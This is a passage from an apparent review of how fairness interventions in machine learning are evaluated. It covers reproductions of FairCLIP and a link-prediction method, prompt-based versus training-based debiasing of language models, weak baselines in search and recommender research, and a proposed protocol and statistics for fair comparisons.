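The released code lowered AUC by 4 to 6 points for every attribute and widened the gap for race and gender. The second version did best on gender, the attribute Bakker and colleagues had tuned it on. There it matched the AUC of plain fine-tuning and had a smaller gap. But the gap for plain fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three runs, so the difference could easily be chance. The gaps for language are even less certain, because only 1.7 percent of the patients preferred Spanish, which would be about 34 people in the test set.

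Bakker and colleagues concluded that neither version improved performance or fairness. Three runs cannot rule out a modest benefit for one attribute, but they do not support the original claim of a general benefit. A further test, predicting gender from face photographs, also found no clear benefit. Every model had an AUC above 98 percent, and the penalty changed the equalized odds gap between racial groups by about one point, less than the variation between runs.

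It is unclear why the two teams' results differ. FairCLIP led plain fine-tuning by about two points of AUC in the original paper but trailed it by at least four in the reproduction. If Luo and colleagues chose both models on the test set, that would have inflated both scores, so it would not explain the reversal by itself. Bakker and colleagues sent them preliminary results and questions but got no reply.

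### A smaller distance without a smaller gap

The penalty in the released code did shrink the distance it targeted. When Bakker and colleagues applied it to race, the distance was 31 for Black patients and 29 for Asian patients, compared with about 12,200 and about 4,800 after plain fine-tuning. But AUC for Black patients was 3 points lower than with plain fine-tuning, and the equalized odds gap between racial groups was wider. A model trained to equalize scores across languages had slightly larger distances for all three racial groups than the model trained on race, but its equalized odds gap between those groups was 7.0 points, less than half as large.

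The second version shrank the distances less reliably. When trained on race, it produced a smaller distance than plain fine-tuning for Asian patients but larger distances for Black and White patients. The released code is therefore the better test of what happens when the penalty does shrink the distances.

The penalty can make image-note similarities more alike across groups without making diagnoses fairer. It depends on how closely each image matches the patient's own note, whereas a diagnosis depends on which of two captions the image is closer to. If the similarities had exactly the same distribution in two groups, the penalty would be zero, but the model could still detect glaucoma in 90 percent of the ill patients in one group and 60 percent in the other. Measuring the distance between the distributions is a useful check that the code works, but finding out whether diagnoses have become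 fairer requires comparing the groups' error rates.

Methods that do narrow CLIP's gaps tend to make it less accurate. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) compares its new method with seven existing ones using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On CelebA, all eight reduced the largest equalized odds gap from 30 points to between 21 and 25, but lowered F1 from 60.7 to between 55.6 and 58.5. On a second dataset, FACET, the existing methods lost at least 8 points of F1 and reduced the largest gap by at most 3.3 points. The new method reduced the gap by a similar amount and lost only 0.6 points of F1.

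### Earlier attempts to remove bias from text

Researchers working on text had encountered the proxy problem years earlier. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and researchers measured a word's gender bias by how far it leaned towards "he" or "she". Two well-known methods removed most of that lean from words such as "nurse". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words that had originally leaned most and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original male or female lean in 92.5 percent of cases after the first method, down from 99.9 percent, and in 85.6 percent after the second, down from 100 percent. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

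Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, tested five methods on GPT-2, BERT and two relatives of BERT. Two of their benchmarks measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to its opposite, with 50 percent as the ideal. A model choosing at random also scores 50 percent, so a method can improve the score by damaging the model. The method that lowered GPT-2's gender score most, from 62.7 to 56.1 percent on one benchmark, also more than doubled its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The most reliable method, Self-Debias, involved no training. It uses a prompt to identify words the model would favour in a discriminatory text, then makes those words less likely. It lowered the same score only to 60.8 percent but raised perplexity by 6 percent.

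### Prompts against further training

Later language models answer questions and follow instructions, so the simplest intervention is to ask them to avoid bias. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared four methods based on prompts with four that train the model further:

- *Self-awareness* adds a warning about a type of bias to the question.
- *Self-reflection* asks the model to check its first answer for bias and answer again.
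- *Self-help* asks the model to rewrite the question so that it does not invite bias, then puts the new question to it in a fresh session.
- *Chain of thought* asks the model to reason step by step about avoiding bias.
- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on anti-stereotypical answers.
- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains it to prefer those answers to stereotypical ones.
- *Safe RLHF* trains it with separate scores for helpfulness and harm.
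- *Task vector* first trains a biased copy of the model, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.

They tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. One set of questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of situations that invite stereotypes. In one, a jogger and a wheelchair user share an office, and the model is asked which of them is productive, though the question gives no evidence either way. The other set, FairMT-Bench, consists of five-question conversations in which only the last answer is scored. The *bias-free score* is the share of answers that are not biased. Declining to choose counts as bias-free on both sets, and an anti-stereotypical answer also counts on BBQ.

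The table averages the scores of the four models on which all eight methods ran.

| Method | BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58% | 69% |
| Self-awareness | 66% | 91% |
| Self-reflection | 75% | 87% |
| Self-help | 88% | 76% |
| Chain of thought | 81% | 95% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56% | 74% |
| DPO | 62% | 74% |
| Task vector | 83% | 74% |
| Safe RLHF | 44% | 60% |

Prompts generally did better than the training methods, and on the conversations even the weakest prompt beat every training method on average. Task vector came close to the best prompts on BBQ, but it damaged the models. On a test of everyday cause and effect, two of the four lost 34 percentage points of accuracy. The other training methods hardly changed the models' general abilities.

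The comparison was not entirely equal, because supervised fine-tuning, DPO and task vector all used stereotype sentences from another benchmark. These sentences contrast one definite claim about a person with another, so a model does not learn from them to say that it cannot tell, which is the best answer to most of the test questions. Training examples with that answer might have narrowed the prompts' lead.

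### Irrelevant sentences as a control

Adding an instruction also makes the prompt longer and changes its wording, and either can alter a model's answers. Rewording alone changed the answers in Tan and colleagues' wavy-hair test. A lower bias score after adding an instruction might therefore not be due to what the instruction asks for. Researchers can test this by adding a similar sentence unrelated to bias instead, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

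Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) included such a control in *Bias after Prompting*. They asked models which person the pronoun refers to in the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias, each of which mentions two occupations and a pronoun. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she", then averaged the size of these differences over 40 occupations. The controls were three trivial statements, such as "all people are alive". The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

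| Added to the question | Average bias, points | Accuracy on unambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.8 | 94.9% |
| A neutral sentence (average of three) | 28.9 | 95.3% |
| An instruction to avoid bias | 25.8 | 94.2% |
| A request to reconsider the answer | 29.6 | 93.6% |
| A first pass with neutral placeholders | 5.7 | 90.3% |
| "Most" people in each occupation defy the stereotype | 9.3 | 96.0% |
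| "All" people in each occupation defy the stereotype | 18.1 | 87.9% |

Asking the model to reconsider did no better than telling it that all people are alive. The plain instruction did only slightly better than the control. The last three methods reduced bias far more than a change of wording did, so their effect is real, at least on this model. But the two anti-stereotype methods have limited practical use, because someone must know in advance which stereotypes the test contains. The "all" version also overcorrected, making the model more accurate on sentences that contradicted stereotypes (95 percent) than on those that matched them (80 percent).

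The control is imperfect too, because a request to reconsider gives the model a second attempt and the neutral sentences do not. A closer control would ask for a second answer without mentioning bias.

### When correcting one bias affects others

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether reducing one kind of bias makes others worse. They applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, race, religion and profession in turn, and measured all four kinds of bias each time. Two methods remove a "bias direction" from the model's internal activations, at one layer or at five. A third, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to the prompt.

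Their main score combines a model's coherence *L*, the percentage of cases in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one, with its stereotype score *S*:

score = *L* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50

The score on the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6 percent of the 160 experiments. Scores on the other three kinds of bias worsened significantly in 31.5 percent of 480 measurements.

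The combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, so these figures do not show that one bias was exchanged for another. If *L* is 90 and *S* is 60, the score is 72. A method that reduces *S* to 55 but *L* to 75 lowers the score to 67.5, even though the model prefers stereotypes less often. Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, so part of the spillover is probably general damage to the model. But Chand and colleagues also plotted the stereotype scores alone, and in many experiments the targeted score improved while others got worse. Religion scores changed the most, both for better and for worse, but there were only 78 religion examples, so one changed preference moves that score by 1.3 points.

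Spillover can also help. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO on gender examples alone did about as well across nine kinds of bias as DPO on examples of every kind. Because researchers cannot assume the direction of the effect, they need to measure the biases they did not target.

### Why prompts win one comparison and fail in another

In Chand and colleagues' study, the instruction reduced the targeted stereotype score in 18 of 40 experiments (45 percent). A method with no effect would do so about half the time. BiasEdit reduced the score in 72.5 percent, but Chand and colleagues appear to have trained it on the test examples, which would favour it.

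The failure of the prompts is less surprising given that seven of the ten models were, judging by their names, base versions, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The study also compared the probabilities the models gave to ready-made sentences instead of examining their answers, so it measured associations that an instruction may leave in place even when it changes what the model writes. BiasFreeBench used models built for conversation and judged their replies.

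Asking models to reconsider their answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's bias-free score on BBQ from 52 to 83 percent, but it did not reduce the bias of Llama 3 8B, a model from the same family, on WinoBias. The most likely reason for the difference is that a model can always avoid bias on Xu and colleagues' BBQ questions by declining to choose. A model that declined every question would score 100 percent, much as giving everyone the same decision satisfies demographic parity. Xu and colleagues left out the BBQ questions whose text supplies an answer, which would have shown whether the model declined too often. Half the WinoBias sentences have a correct answer, so a model that declined too often would lose accuracy.

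Sivakumar and colleagues also used a stricter test of prompts, which was their main one. They checked whether a model's biases before prompting correlate with those afterwards, and concluded that no prompt consistently prevented this "bias transfer". But a correlation can stay high even when the biases shrink. If a model's biases for four occupations fall from 40, 20, −20 and −40 points to 4, 2, −2 and −4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although nine tenths of the bias has gone. The placeholder method cut Llama 3 8B's average bias by four fifths, yet the correlation was still 0.69.

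For models that follow instructions, a prompt is therefore a serious alternative to further training for stopping unsupported assumptions in replies. The evidence that prompting removes the underlying associations is weak. Prompts may also work better on larger models. Xu and colleagues found this pattern across five sizes of Qwen2.5, while the results of further training hardly changed with size. All the models in these three studies are well behind those in use at the end of 2026, so the size of prompting's advantage today is uncertain.

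## How benchmarking could be reformed

The re-evaluations of fairness interventions repeatedly found untuned baselines, unequal slack, and models chosen on test data or by different rules. These faults also occur outside fairness research. When researchers in four other areas reran published methods under equal conditions, much of the reported progress shrank. Later studies in two of those areas checked whether practice had improved.

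### What happened in other fields

Researchers who study search engines test their methods on shared collections of documents and queries from TREC, an annual evaluation campaign. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) analysed about a decade of results on these collections and found little evidence that search had improved, although dozens of papers reported gains. A companion paper from the same year, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), surveyed 108 papers. On one collection, a free search engine called Terrier scored higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

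In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016), Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues showed that readers had partly misread these findings. The best-known graphs combined results for short queries with results for longer ones, which are easier to answer well. Kharazmi and colleagues kept only the short queries and found that published methods had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection.

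The criticism of weak baselines has stronger support. Kharazmi and colleagues applied nine techniques for making search results more varied to 71 existing systems. One technique significantly improved 95 percent of the weak systems, 60 percent of the medium ones and 10 percent of the strong ones, and some techniques made strong systems significantly worse. Improving a weak baseline is therefore poor evidence that a technique will improve a strong one.

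Conferences held workshops and sessions on reproducibility after 2009, but Kharazmi and colleagues (2016) found that strong baselines were still uncommon in research on diversifying search results. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin (2018) carefully tuned an older method that matches keywords and then adds related words to the query. It equalled the best neural network in one new paper, with an average precision of 0.297, and beat the best neural network in another, 0.299 to 0.272. Lin picked the two papers as examples, so they do not show how common the problem was.

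Recommender systems, which suggest products or films, have a similar history. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to rerun 18 neural methods from leading conferences. They could reproduce seven, and simple methods often beat six of those. A longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 neural methods.

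The main recommender systems conference opened a track for reproducibility papers in 2020. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) counted 51 papers in the track by 2025, with the yearly number rising from 2 to 22. It concluded that transparency and documentation had improved but experimental habits had changed little. The papers mostly used the same few datasets and accuracy measures as the rest of the field, and 29 of the 50 analysed did not report how they split the data.

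Researchers were still comparing new methods with weak baselines. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) tested five recent systems that try to infer what a user wants to do. Each did worse than at least one traditional method. Only 5 of the 13 relevant papers (38 percent) came with code that ran, compared with 39 percent in the 2019 study. The sample covers one small area, and Shehzad and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found complex models that beat well-tuned traditional ones.

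Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues found that most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. At least two later papers account for the tuning budget when comparing scores. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) compares methods by the best score a user could expect after training a fixed number of models. *Mind the (optimality) Gap* (2023) plots the best score against the tuning budget, using more than 25,000 trained GANs. These papers show that researchers can report results this way, though two examples do not establish a trend.

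The fourth area is metric learning, which trains models to place similar items close together. Papers had reported dramatic accuracy gains over the years. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave et al., 2020) corrected for unequal network designs and selection on test data, and found that the newest methods were only marginally better than classic ones, and sometimes no better.

### Why weak baselines persist

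Weak baselines enter papers in several well-documented ways. One is that many researchers do not report how they tuned their baselines, or whether they did. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) reports that 78 percent of papers in that field gave no information about baseline tuning, and none listed the best settings found for the baselines.

Researchers sometimes restrict the baselines to make a comparison fair. Recommenders represent each user and item as a list of numbers, and the best length of that list varies by method and dataset. Shehzad and colleagues found that all five papers had fixed this length for at least some baselines instead of tuning it. One gave every model a length of 64 "for a fair comparison", but a fair comparison would give every method the same opportunity to be tuned.

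Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues describe a neural recommender that many later papers used as a leading baseline, although simple methods beat it on one dataset and a standard linear method beat it on another. Researchers who compare new neural methods only with older neural methods can report steady progress without beating simple ones. Similarly, most fairness papers on inprocessing leave postprocessing methods out of their comparisons.

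Training time is another obstacle. On Shehzad and colleagues' hardware, one of the recommenders took about 33 hours to train on its largest dataset, while a traditional method took less than three minutes. Trying 40 settings for the recommender would take about 54 days. A team that must tune several such methods as baselines has a strong reason to copy settings from earlier papers.

The reasons for these habits are harder to establish. Lin suspects confirmation bias, because a well-tuned baseline can only reduce the apparent lead of the researcher's own method. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) suggests a more innocent explanation, that a search over settings is often incomplete and cannot replace experience with a method. Both are plausible, and they call for different remedies. Requiring a tuning budget would counter bias, but a researcher who searches the wrong range will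 still end up with a weak baseline. Asking the baseline's inventors for a suitable range would help more in that case.

### A protocol for fairness comparisons

The re-evaluations together suggest the following procedure. The order of the steps matters because researchers who make the early choices after seeing results can pick those that favour their method.

1. *Declare the fairness metric, the slack and the information available at decision time.* With more than a hundred metrics in use, almost any method will look good on some of them. The available information determines which methods can compete. Where people's groups are unknown, group-specific thresholds serve only as a reference point.

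2. *Give every method the same tuning budget, including the baselines.* More tries find better settings, whatever the merits of the method. Equal numbers of settings favour slow methods and equal computing time favours fast ones, so a careful paper reports both. For recommenders, *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) recommends at least 40 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier results to choose the next setting.

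3. *Include group-specific thresholds and tuned ordinary training.* These are the simple methods that have most often matched more complicated ones. Thresholds should start from the same base model as the new method, or from its unprocessed scores if it has its own training procedure. Random label replacement is too easy to beat to take their place. Image researchers should add balanced data, and language researchers a plain prompt.

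4. *Fix one rule for choosing the final model, and apply it to validation data.* Otherwise a difference in rules can produce an apparent improvement by itself, as Zong and colleagues' medical tests showed.

5. *Compare accuracy at equal slack, using the disparities measured in the results.* Suppose a new method is 78 percent accurate with a gap of 4 points, and the baseline is 77 percent accurate with a gap of 2 or 79 percent accurate with a gap of 6. Using each version of the baseline for a random half of people gives 78 percent accuracy and a gap of at most 4 points. The new method has only tied with it.

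6. *Report each group's results.* The gap alone can hide levelling down, so readers need each group's accuracy and error rates, along with its size.

7. *Repeat everything over several random splits of the data.* All methods should use the same splits, so that researchers can subtract the baseline's result from the new method's on each one. This removes the luck that affects both methods equally, such as an unusually easy test set.

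### What ten splits can show

Suppose a team follows these steps with ten splits. At equal slack, the new method is on average 1.0 percentage point more accurate than the baseline, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The usual 95 percent interval for the average is

1.0 ± 2.26 × 2.0/√10

where 2.26 is the multiplier for ten observations. The interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4. A lead of two points is compatible with the results, and so is a small disadvantage. The team cannot claim an improvement, but it cannot claim that the methods are equal either.

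Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes ten independent experiments and the splits overlap. If each split trains on two thirds of the records, any two training sets share on average two thirds of their records, and any two test sets share a third. If the dataset happens to contain people who suit the new method, the method benefits in many of the splits at once.

This affects the calculation in two ways. Averaging over splits does not cancel luck that the splits share. Shared luck also moves the ten differences in the same direction, so it does not show up in their standard deviation. If any two differences have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error of the average over *n* splits is about

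*s* √(1/*n* + *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*))

where *s* is the observed standard deviation. With no correlation, this reduces to the usual formula.

| Correlation between splits | 95% interval for the lead, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 to 2.4 |
| 0.1 | −1.1 to 3.1 |
| 1/3 | −2.5 to 4.5 |

Researchers cannot measure *ρ* reliably from the ten results. A common rule of thumb sets *ρ* to the share of records in the test set, which is a third here.

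Adding more splits of the same data helps much less than it appears to. With 1,000 splits and the same average and standard deviation, the usual interval would shrink to between 0.9 and 1.1, which looks conclusive. With a correlation of only 0.1, the more realistic interval would still run from −0.3 to 2.3. To narrow it further, the team needs data on more people.

### Shared datasets and analysis choices

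*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduced FairGround to provide more data for benchmarking. It contains 44 datasets and software that downloads, prepares and splits them in a standard way. Combining the datasets with different protected attributes gives 136 test scenarios. The smallest dataset has 118 records and the largest more than 3.2 million. Nearly 60 percent of the datasets come from the United States.

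Simson and colleagues ran seven interventions and an ordinary logistic regression on every scenario with five random splits, training 5,440 models in total. The methods' rankings changed considerably between scenarios, and no method was consistently best. Many interventions changed a score by no more than 0.01. How well the other features predicted a person's group was among the best predictors of how much a method would change the equalized odds gap.

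Simson and colleagues present these rankings as an illustration, and the rankings do not settle which intervention is best. They are based on changes in accuracy and disparity relative to logistic regression, without comparing the methods at the same level of disparity. Learned fair representations ranked well here but did poorly in Cruz and Hardt's experiment, which compared accuracy at each level of disparity. Both results can be right if the method reduces disparity but loses a lot of accuracy.

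FairGround also includes smaller collections for researchers who cannot run all 136 scenarios. An algorithm adds one scenario at a time, choosing those on which the interventions' results have been least alike. The smallest collection has five scenarios, so the same experiment would need 200 models instead of 5,440. Because the algorithm selects for disagreement, an average over these five is a poor estimate of a method's typical performance, but they are more useful for finding where it fails.

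ABCFair, the 2024 benchmark by Defrance and colleagues, addresses the first step of the protocol. Its users specify the protected groups, the fairness criterion and the type of output before they compare methods. Its results for thresholds showed that the type of output alone can change which methods do best. The benchmark also checks which methods meet a given limit on disparity, so a method cannot gain accuracy by ignoring the limit.

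Preparing the data involves choices too. In 2024 Simson and co-authors published one paper on careless data practices in fairness research and another proposing that researchers report results across all reasonable analysis choices. The options in the FairGround software can produce 96 versions of a single dataset. Users have two choices of columns, three ways to handle missing values and two basic ways to turn an outcome into yes or no. They can also combine protected attributes or keep them separate, merge small groups or leave them alone, and encode categories in two ways.

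A paper normally reports results on one version of a dataset. If a new method beats thresholds in 90 of the 96 versions, its lead does not depend much on how the researchers prepared the data. If it wins in 50, they could have reported a win or a loss depending on which version they chose, and neither choice would have looked improper. The versions share most of the same people, so the 90 wins are not independent evidence. Some versions also address different questions. For example, FairGround by default merges all minority groups into one when it converts data to a yes-or-no format, which can hide a disparity that affects only one of them.

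### What reproducibility studies add

A benchmark compares many methods, while a reproducibility study checks one paper closely. The reproduction of FairCLIP found no general benefit from the method. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, August 2026) reported a more favourable outcome from reproducing a 2025 paper by Mattos and colleagues on link prediction, which social networks use to suggest new connections.

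Earlier researchers had often checked only whether a system treats links within a group and links between groups alike. Links between two women and links between two men both count as links within a group, so the system can pass this check while placing nearly all the links between women at the bottom of the list. Mattos and colleagues made three claims:

- The usual demographic parity check misses such differences.
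- A measure called NDKL detects them. At each position in the list, it compares the mix of pairs so far with the mix in the whole network, and it gives the top positions more weight.
- Their postprocessing method, MORAL, reduces the differences while keeping the suggestions accurate. It builds the list by repeatedly adding whichever type of pair brings the mix closest to the target.

All three claims held, but only after Oldenburg and colleagues corrected the code. It had computed the target mix from individual people instead of pairs, and it lacked the NDKL measure and the procedure for splitting the data.

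The comparison with an older reranking method changed completely. The table shows precision (the share of the top 1,000 suggestions that were real links), averaged over three runs in the reproduction.

| Network | Older method: original → rerun | MORAL: original → rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Facebook | 0.00 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.97 |
| German credit | 0.55 → 0.95 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
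| NBA | 0.21 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Pokec-n | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 1.00 |
| Pokec-z | 0.01 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 1.00 |

In the original paper, the older method made almost no correct suggestions on four of the six networks. In the reproduction, it tied with MORAL on all six, as expected of two methods that rerank the same scores. The original figures were worse than random guessing, which suggests a fault in the experiment.

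MORAL still produced a fairer ranking by its own measure, NDKL, scoring at most 0.01, where zero is ideal, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the older method. It also did better on a second measure of exposure, which it had not directly optimised. But the older method was just as precise and nearly as fair on NDKL, while a reader of the original paper would have concluded that it was useless.

*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* points out that rerunning the original code can reproduce a result without showing that the experiment was sound. For example, if the original experiment used an untuned baseline, the rerun will too. The link-prediction study was informative because its researchers rebuilt faulty parts and reran the baselines as well as the new method.

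### Objections to stricter benchmarks

Large searches could exclude small laboratories. The experiments by Cruz and Hardt and by Tan and colleagues each took more than 10,000 processor-hours. If journals required such searches for publication, few university groups could propose new methods.

Checking a single claim can take far less computing time. The main reproduction by Oldenburg and colleagues used 18 hours on graphics processors. A small group can also compare all methods using ten settings per method and report that limit. Larger groups can make that comparison easier by publishing every run. With 50 published runs, for example, anyone can draw random sets of ten and calculate how good the best of ten usually is. Armstrong and colleagues built a public database of search results in 2009 partly so that researchers could compare their own systems with existing ones.

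Sharing benchmarks also makes overfitting more likely. When hundreds of teams test ideas on the same public data and publish the ones that work, some methods will succeed by chance, just as some settings do when a single paper tries many. Using validation data properly does not prevent this, because the selection happens between papers. One remedy is to retest leading methods on data collected after they were designed. The American Community Survey, the source of the census tasks, could supply such data because it is conducted every year.

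Abandoning shared data would be worse, because nobody can tell whether a field is advancing when its papers have so few datasets in common. Armstrong and colleagues found 83 different test collections in the 108 papers they reviewed, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found more than 20 recommendation datasets, most of which appeared in only one or two papers.

Stricter comparisons may also discourage new ideas that do not yet perform well. Armstrong and colleagues expected their proposals to make many current papers unpublishable. Lin would accept a paper whose method falls short of the best results if the paper reports this and offers some insight. For fairness research, that would mean publishing an intervention that performs worse than thresholds if the paper explains why a disparity arises or the intervention works where thresholds cannot.

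Even a careful comparison cannot show that its metric measures injustice. MORAL's target, for example, is the mix of links already present in the network. If past discrimination kept two groups apart, a perfect NDKL score means the suggestions will keep them apart to the same degree. Oldenburg and colleagues therefore describe the target as a way to avoid amplifying existing bias, not to correct it. Simson and colleagues warn that their collection could encourage a superficial, purely numerical idea of fairness. A benchmark can show that one method loses less accuracy than another at the same disparity, but whether that disparity is the right one to reduce depends on the decision and the people it affects.
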